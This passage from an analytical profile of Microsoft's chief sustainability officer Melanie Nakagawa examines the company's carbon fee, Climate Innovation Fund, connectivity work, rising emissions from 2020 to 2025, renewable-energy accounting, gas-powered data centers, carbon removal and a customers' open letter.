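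That system included an internal carbon fee, which each division paid on its emissions. The fee was small relative to Microsoft's profits. At the full rate of $15 a ton, the 4.2 million tons from capital goods in 2021 would have cost about $63 million, while GeekWire reported profits of $18.8 billion for a single quarter that year. A fee that size might persuade a manager to choose cleaner concrete, but it would hardly stop a profitable data center from being built. In March 2022, Microsoft said it would raise the fee at an accelerating rate, starting with $100 a ton for business travel, a far smaller source of emissions than capital goods.

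Power purchasing was also another executive's responsibility. Microsoft's *Bobby Hollis posts* identifies Hollis, who joined in 2023 as vice president for energy, as the leader of the company's worldwide energy procurement and carbon removal strategy. It is unclear whether he reports to Nakagawa. She speaks publicly for Microsoft's total emissions, which other executives largely determine.

### The job in practice

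A few months after starting, Nakagawa described a typical day in Fast Company's *A day in the life of a chief sustainability officer*. She worked in Seattle, and by the time she woke up, the policy staff in Washington, D.C., had emailed her about regulation, transmission lines and clean power projects. Later she might discuss a carbon removal purchase and a project to replenish water supplies with her team, then meet employees who wanted to work on sustainability. Her staff included project managers, lawyers and people with several doctorates in environmental science.

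When asked how sustainability work reached the rest of a large company, Nakagawa pointed to the backing of Nadella, Smith and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, and to a "volunteer army" of employees. She did not mention any power to give orders, which fits Smith's description.

She also said that lower-emission building materials were needed, along with batteries or other storage that can supply power when there is no sun or wind. Such materials would directly address the emissions problem of 2021, since concrete and steel were part of the category that had grown most.

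### The Climate Innovation Fund

Nakagawa told Fast Company that the project that excited her most was the Climate Innovation Fund, through which Microsoft had promised in 2020 to invest $1 billion over four years. Investing the money has taken longer than planned. The fund had allocated $471 million by March 2022, and Microsoft's *Climate Innovation Fund* gives a total of $806 million, so more than half of that total was allocated before she arrived. The sustainability and finance teams run the fund together, and each investment has a lead from each team.

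Unlike Princeville, the fund puts some of its money into first-of-a-kind commercial plants, which usually cost too much for venture capital and are too risky for banks. Microsoft may then become a customer. For example, Microsoft bought a stake in Stegra, a Swedish company building a steel plant that uses hydrogen made with renewable power instead of coal, and arranged for its suppliers to buy the steel for data centers. This is the same idea as the First Movers Coalition, which Nakagawa had promoted at the White House.

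Such projects save few tons per dollar because early plants are expensive. According to Microsoft's *Building Markets for Sustainable Growth* (2025), the fund therefore also estimates how much each investment will speed up later projects by making the technology cheaper. The reasoning is sound, as solar power also started out expensive. But these estimates are model projections, which the paper calls speculative.

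In Sustainability Magazine (2026), Nakagawa said that on average "every dollar we’ve invested has attracted 15 more". This matches the company's count of $12 billion in later financing against the $806 million. But the 2025 paper, for which she wrote the foreword, reports $12 per dollar invested directly in companies, and $15 only when it includes money placed with outside fund managers. The organizations that received the money supplied the figures, and Microsoft did not verify them.

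The word "attracted" is harder to defend. If Microsoft puts $10 million into a fund and pension funds put in $150 million, the ratio is 15 even if they all would have invested anyway. The fund also has no mandate to lead investment rounds, so another investor leads any round it joins. Microsoft's money and orders surely helped some of these companies, especially those building their first plants, but the ratio includes all the money invested after Microsoft's, and it is unknown how much of that Microsoft brought in.

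### Digital connectivity

Nakagawa later also took on internet access in poorer and rural areas. Microsoft's Airband Initiative works with internet and energy providers, nonprofits and governments to extend high-speed connections, and in 2022 the company promised to reach 250 million people by the end of 2025. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 250 million*, published on February 24, 2026, Nakagawa announced that the company had reached more than 299 million people, including over 124 million in Africa.

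She probably took over late in that effort. A biography published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, in March 2024 described her job only in terms of carbon, water and waste. That October, another corporate vice president, Teresa Hutson, was still signing Microsoft's blog posts on connectivity. By September 2025 the sustainability team had become the Energy, Connectivity, and Sustainability team. Much of the credit for the 299 million therefore belongs to Hutson, to Vickie Robinson, who ran Airband, and to the local companies that built the networks.

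The number includes everyone within "connectivity coverage", whether or not they are online. Someone may live in range of a new network but be unable to afford a phone. In her post, Nakagawa acknowledged the problem and said the next phase would focus on whether people use the connection, with more attention to electricity, devices and training. She also announced a collaboration with Starlink, the satellite internet service. In Kenya, the two companies and a local provider, Mawingu Networks, are connecting 450 community hubs, such as farmers' cooperatives.

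She cited Zambia to show what access can do. There, 12 percent of the population uses generative AI, compared with 34 percent of people with internet access. This is roughly what one would expect if a third of Zambians were online and nobody else could use AI. It shows that a connection is necessary, but people who are already online tend to be richer and live in cities, so a newly connected village may well have a lower rate.

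### Her current position

Nakagawa was still Chief Sustainability Officer and a corporate vice president when she gave the keynote address at Columbia Climate School's Class Day on May 15, 2026. The school described her as leading Microsoft's sustainability strategy and targets, as well as its global work on connectivity. She told the graduates that climate progress comes from coalitions, that they didn't need to worry if their careers had no obvious pattern yet, and that they should go where the action is, "even if you have to use a side door" (Columbia Climate School, 2026).

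That July she and Smith signed the foreword to the company's annual environmental report. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), which reprints the foreword, kept the carbon, water and waste goals but said the context had changed and "so must our approach". Microsoft's *Author* page for her still listed the same title in late November 2026.

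## Microsoft's climate record during her tenure

In fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025), the latest year with published figures, Microsoft emitted about 20.3 million metric tons of greenhouse gases. That was 58 percent more than in 2020, the baseline for its goals, and 49 percent more than in fiscal 2022, the last full year before Nakagawa arrived. The figures below, in millions of metric tons, come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

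| Fiscal year | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total | Scope 2 without credit for clean power purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 12.31 | 12.88 | 4.33 |
| 2021 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 13.22 | 13.77 | 5.01 |
| 2022 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 13.21 | 13.64 | 6.38 |
| 2023 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 15.57 | 16.11 | 8.08 |
| 2024 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 15.81 | 16.21 | 9.96 |
| 2025 | 0.17 | 2.71 | 17.41 | 20.29 | 12.03 |

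Microsoft revises its past emissions figures as its methods change. It first reported a 2020 total of 11.6 million tons, and has since added emissions from the game company Activision Blizzard King and newer data from suppliers. The table follows Microsoft's own criteria, which differ slightly from the standard accounting rules. Under the standard rules, the 2025 total is 21.1 million tons.

Two inconsistencies in the emissions data matter more. From 2025, Microsoft stopped counting one kind of renewable energy certificate but left those certificates in its figures for earlier years. In 2022 and 2025, it also credited renewable power against the electricity customers use to run Xbox and Surface devices, but it did not do so in 2023 or 2024. Without that credit, emissions would have risen about 5 percent in 2022, so the footprint Nakagawa took over was less stable than it looked.

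Revenue nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and emissions per dollar of revenue fell 18 percent. Microsoft's goal, however, concerns total emissions.

### How data centers add to each scope

Microsoft's Scope 1 emissions include exhaust from backup generators and refrigerants that leak from cooling equipment. The company's diesel use rose by half in 2025, but Scope 1 is still less than 1 percent of its footprint.

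Running and cooling the servers adds to Scope 2 emissions. Microsoft's electricity use rose from 10.8 million megawatt-hours in 2020 to 37 million in 2025, with a 24 percent increase in the last year. The right-hand column of the table shows roughly how much the local grids emitted to supply that electricity.

The largest effect is in Scope 3, where emissions from capital goods such as buildings and servers rose 44 percent in 2025, from 6.3 million tons to 9 million. Companies normally count these emissions in the year they acquire a building or server. A construction boom therefore raises reported emissions before the servers start running and using electricity.

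Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes a 30 percent cut in the embodied emissions of each data center design and trial buildings framed partly in timber. But if Microsoft built twice as many data centers, each with 30 percent lower embodied emissions, the total embodied emissions would still rise 40 percent.

### Growth and the end of certificates

Microsoft's emissions rose 25.1 percent, or 4.1 million tons, in 2025. In the foreword to the July 2026 report, Smith and Nakagawa named data center expansion and the end of certain certificate purchases as the two main causes, but did not say how much each contributed.

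A renewable energy certificate records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable power, and the owner can sell it separately from the power. Microsoft could buy certificates from an old hydroelectric dam and report zero emissions for the same amount of its own electricity, even though the dam would have run anyway. Microsoft stopped these short-term purchases in February 2025 and left them out of its emissions accounts for the whole fiscal year. It now relies on long-term contracts called power purchase agreements, which help developers borrow money to build new wind or solar farms.

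Scope 2 emissions rose by 2.4 million tons, with three-quarters of the increase in Asia. They would probably have stayed near their old level if Microsoft had kept buying certificates. On that assumption, ending the purchases explains about 60 percent of the reported rise in total emissions, which would otherwise have grown about 10 percent.

That understates growth, because the credit for customers' devices took 1 million tons off the 2025 total but nothing off the 2024 total. Without that credit or the end of the certificates, growth would have raised emissions by about 16 percent, or 2.6 million tons, slightly more than the end of the certificates added.

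GeekWire reported that emissions rose 18 percent at Google and 16 percent at Amazon in the latest year. Microsoft's headline increase is the largest of the three, but its underlying growth looks similar to theirs. The comparison is rough because Amazon's footprint includes its delivery network and Microsoft's fiscal year ended six months before the calendar year that the other two use.

Ending the use of certificates added emissions to Microsoft's reported total that earlier totals had left out, but it did not increase the carbon dioxide released into the air. In 2024, long-term contracts and renewable power already on local grids covered 78 percent of Microsoft's electricity. The other 22 percent would have produced about 2.2 million tons of emissions, based on the average for the grids it used.

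Nakagawa defended the decision in Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). She said it raises reported emissions in the near term but "actually helps expand carbon-free electricity capacity". S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) largely agreed, provided Microsoft follows through on its investments. The decision counts in Nakagawa's favor because it made the company's accounts more accurate, even though it made its record look worse.

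### Full matching and rising emissions

Five months before the July report, Nakagawa and Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data centers, announced in *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* (2026) that the company had matched all its annual electricity use with renewable energy. Since 2020, Microsoft had contracted for 40 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 26 countries, and 19 gigawatts of that was running.

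The matching claim is compatible with rising emissions, partly because matching covers only electricity and not, for example, the steel in a new data center. Scope 2 emissions also rose because the claim adds up electricity purchases worldwide, while Scope 2 accounting compares purchases with use in each market.

Suppose a company uses 60 megawatt-hours in the United States and 40 in Asia, and has contracts for 75 renewable megawatt-hours in the United States and 20 in Asia. The other 20 it uses in Asia come from a grid where a quarter of the power is renewable, so 5 of them also count. That brings the total to 100, enough to match all its use. But the 15 spare American megawatt-hours cannot lower its Scope 2 emissions in Asia, where the 20 uncovered ones add 10 tons, at half a ton each. If the company had covered those 20 with certificates the year before, its reported Scope 2 emissions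 would have risen from zero to 10 tons in the year it reached full matching.

Microsoft's figures fit this pattern. Contracts covered 34.5 million of the 37 million megawatt-hours it used, and renewable power on local grids made up the difference. If the remaining 2.5 million had caused all 2.7 million tons of Scope 2 emissions, each megawatt-hour would have emitted more than a ton, which is more than a typical coal plant emits. Contracts must therefore have left more than 2.5 million megawatt-hours uncovered in Asia and Europe, while exceeding local use elsewhere. The surplus was probably in North America, which used 56 percent of the electricity, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. Microsoft reported 1,232 tons of Scope 2 emissions there, although the local grids emitted 6.3 million tons to supply it.

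Microsoft says it returned more water than it withdrew for the first time in 2025, 14.3 million cubic meters against 13.3 million. But half of the withdrawals came from areas short of water, and water restored in one river basin does not help another. Nakagawa told Axios that the larger aim was to replenish the same watersheds Microsoft draws from.

### The promise to match every hour

In June 2026, Inside Climate News' *Microsoft's clean energy reversal collides with Virginia's climate goals* reported that Microsoft might retreat from a different and much harder promise, its 2021 "100/100/0" commitment. According to ESG Today's *Microsoft Hits 100% Renewable Electricity Milestone*, the company pledged that by 2030 it would match 100 percent of its electricity, 100 percent of the time, with purchases of zero-carbon energy.

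A data center that uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour needs 2,400 a day. A solar farm that produces 200 an hour for 12 hours also supplies 2,400, so the data center is fully matched over the day or the year. It is only half matched hour by hour, because at night it runs on whatever the grid supplies, often gas. To match the night hours too, Microsoft would need batteries, nuclear plants or other sources of power at night, all of which cost more than buying extra solar power at noon.

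The story began in May with *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, 2026), a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. They said the company was considering whether to delay or abandon its hourly matching target but had made no final decision. The word "reversal" in the June headline therefore overstated the evidence. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was looking for opportunities to keep its annual matching goal but did not comment on the hourly one.

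The June story was about Virginia, where Microsoft is adding data centers while the state tries to meet its own climate commitments. ESG News' *Microsoft’s Virginia Data Center Growth Puts 24/7 Clean Energy Pledge Under Scrutiny* quotes Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club, an environmental group: "Our goals should be aligned. This is Microsoft telling us that they aren't."

When GeekWire asked Nakagawa about the hourly commitment in July, she declined to confirm it. "We still are looking towards opportunities around carbon-free electricity," she said. No final decision appears to have become public since, but her answer suggests she may not have expected the target to survive.

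Even annual matching now looks less secure. In February, Microsoft promised to keep matching all its electricity use with renewable energy (Catenaa, *Microsoft To Keep Buying Renewable Energy For Its Power Needs*, 2026). By May, Alistair Speirs, a general manager in its cloud business, was saying that the milestone might be hard to repeat every year (Nickelsburg, *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI*, 2026). The remaining 21 gigawatts of contracted capacity should start up over about five years, but electricity use will double in a little over three years if it keeps growing 24 percent a year.

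### Gas-powered data centers

Microsoft is also arranging to power some data centers directly with natural gas. In June 2026, it agreed with Chevron on a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant in West Texas that will supply the company for 20 years. In West Virginia, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity at the Monarch Compute Campus, which will be off the grid and run entirely on gas.

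The Texas plant alone could add about 8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year to Microsoft's footprint. Running 90 percent of the time, it would generate about 21 million megawatt-hours a year, more than half of what the company used in 2025, and a modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour.

*Tell Microsoft to act like a climate leader*, a petition by the environmental group Stand.earth, argues that single projects like these could raise the company's emissions by as much as 44 percent. The figure comes from a Fast Company article on the West Virginia campus. It is probably close to an upper limit, because adding about 7 million tons to the 2024 total would require the campus to run at full capacity all year on fairly inefficient generators, and Microsoft to take all the space it has discussed.

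Stand.earth complains more broadly that fossil fuel lobbyists cite new Microsoft data centers as a reason to build more gas infrastructure. The group wants Microsoft to power those centers with new, local renewable energy that is available around the clock. This would address the weakness of annual matching, which lets a company count power from a distant solar farm against electricity it uses from a gas plant.

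Nakagawa told Axios that Microsoft has to balance its climate goals with reliability and the need to get power quickly where the grid is short of capacity. A spokesperson added that the company was exploring ways to mitigate the plants' emissions, but didn't name any. Nakagawa told GeekWire that Microsoft had contracts for 4.7 gigawatts of renewable power in Texas alone, compared with the gas plant's capacity of 2.67 gigawatts. Because wind and solar farms produce about a third of their capacity on average, these contracts would yield about 14 million megawatt-hours a year, or two-thirds of the gas plant's output.

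Her point about speed is somewhat persuasive, since a data center cannot open without power and grid connections can take years. But S&P Global considers renewables faster to build. The length of the contract is harder to defend, because a plant with a 20-year customer will still be burning gas long after 2030. Nakagawa's work on gas for Europe had raised the same problem.

### The 2030 goal and carbon removal

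Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* says in its headline that Nakagawa considers the 2030 target still feasible, but the article contains no such statement from her. In the original July interview, she told GeekWire, "We continue to really be focused around carbon negativity by 2030," which describes an intention rather than a forecast. When Axios asked whether the company was on track, she declined to say so directly, saying instead that many solutions were "not scaling fast enough to keep pace with AI infrastructure growth".

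Nakagawa sounded more confident about Microsoft's climate goals in 2025 than in 2026. In a February 2025 post, summarized in ESG News' *Microsoft CSO Melanie Nakagawa on Progress, Challenges, and AI’s Role*, she acknowledged that the goal felt further away. But when Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* put emissions 23.4 percent above the 2020 baseline, she told GeekWire that "nothing has changed" and that the company remained "laser focused" on its goals. In an interview carried by Changemakr Asia that year, she attributed her confidence to Microsoft's long experience in creating new markets. In 2026 she described a "portfolio approach" that combines carbon removal, clean electricity, and cleaner materials and fuels.

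Creating markets has worked for some technologies, but it is slow. To bring its Scope 3 emissions below half their 2020 level as planned, Microsoft must now cut them by about two-thirds in five years while it keeps building. S&P Global reports that the company projected about $175 billion in capital spending for 2026 and more for 2027.

To offset its remaining emissions, Microsoft added 29 carbon removal projects in 2025, which it expects to remove more than 45 million tons over three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tons a year, compared with the 20 million it emitted. Microsoft would therefore need both deep emissions cuts and far more removal to become carbon negative by 2030.

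Instead, Microsoft appears to have slowed its purchases. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that the company was pausing future purchases, and *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) reported that it had told partners it would pull back from new deals. Nakagawa told Trellis that there was "no change" in Microsoft's interest in such projects. She told GeekWire that the company had not canceled any and was taking "a hard look at each of the deals", but gave no specifics about new purchases. These accounts are compatible, since a company can honor its existing contracts and stay interested while signing very few new ones.

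In the foreword they signed, she and Smith say that Microsoft will refine its strategies but that this "does not mean we are lowering our ambition". The formal goal has not changed. Her refusal to say that the company is on track is more informative than that assurance, and it was honest given these figures.

### AI's energy use and its value for the climate

Nakagawa addressed AI's environmental impact in an April 2024 post on Microsoft's blog, *Sustainable by design: Advancing the sustainability of AI*. She was more open about the conflict by 2026, when she and Smith wrote in the foreword that AI was increasing demand for energy, water, land and materials faster than sustainability solutions could grow. "This tension is real, and it is also productive," they added, because it forces the company to question its assumptions.

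Nakagawa argues for AI's value by citing specific uses. She and Walsh wrote in February that AI tools could help design and permit new power technologies and run the grid more efficiently. She told GeekWire that AI agents could rewrite software so that it uses less energy. The 2026 report also describes work with the University of Washington, in which machine learning helped find a cement mix that contains algae and has a 21 percent smaller effect on the climate.

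These are plausible benefits, but the foreword sets a higher standard when it says Microsoft wants to build technology that "gives more than it uses". Testing that would require an estimate of the emissions that AI prevents, and neither the foreword nor her 2026 interviews provide one. The foreword does estimate that emissions would have reached 34 million tons in 2025 without clean electricity, cleaner fuels, more efficient Xbox consoles and lower-carbon Surface devices, but none of these measures is a use of AI. About two-thirds of the claimed saving appears to be the credit for clean power purchases in Scope 2.

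### The customers' open letter

Since November 1, 2026, the volunteer network ClimateAction.Tech has been collecting signatures from Microsoft's customers. Its *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026) argues that the company's emissions are also its customers' problem. A business that runs its software on Microsoft's cloud has to count the resulting emissions in its own Scope 3 total.

The letter asks Microsoft to restate its 2030 goals as absolute cuts with interim milestones, match its electricity use with clean power hour by hour in each region, and stop new gas projects. It also asks for energy, water and carbon figures for AI services, for example per million tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Microsoft's data sheet does not separate AI from its other computing, so a customer can see that total emissions rose but not how much its own use of AI contributed.

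Some of the letter's evidence is out of date. It says Scope 1 and 2 emissions have fallen about 30 percent since 2020, which was true in 2024. By 2025 they were five times the 2020 level, mostly because Microsoft had stopped counting certificates. The letter also asks for energy and water use by site, and Microsoft had begun publishing figures by location in July.

An early count showed 33 signatures, 18 from organizations and 15 from individuals. Most of the organizations appear to be small consultancies and software firms, so the threat to buy elsewhere matters little unless larger customers join. The organizers plan to send the letter in the first week of January 2027. They want a written reply within 60 days and a meeting with the executives responsible for sustainability.
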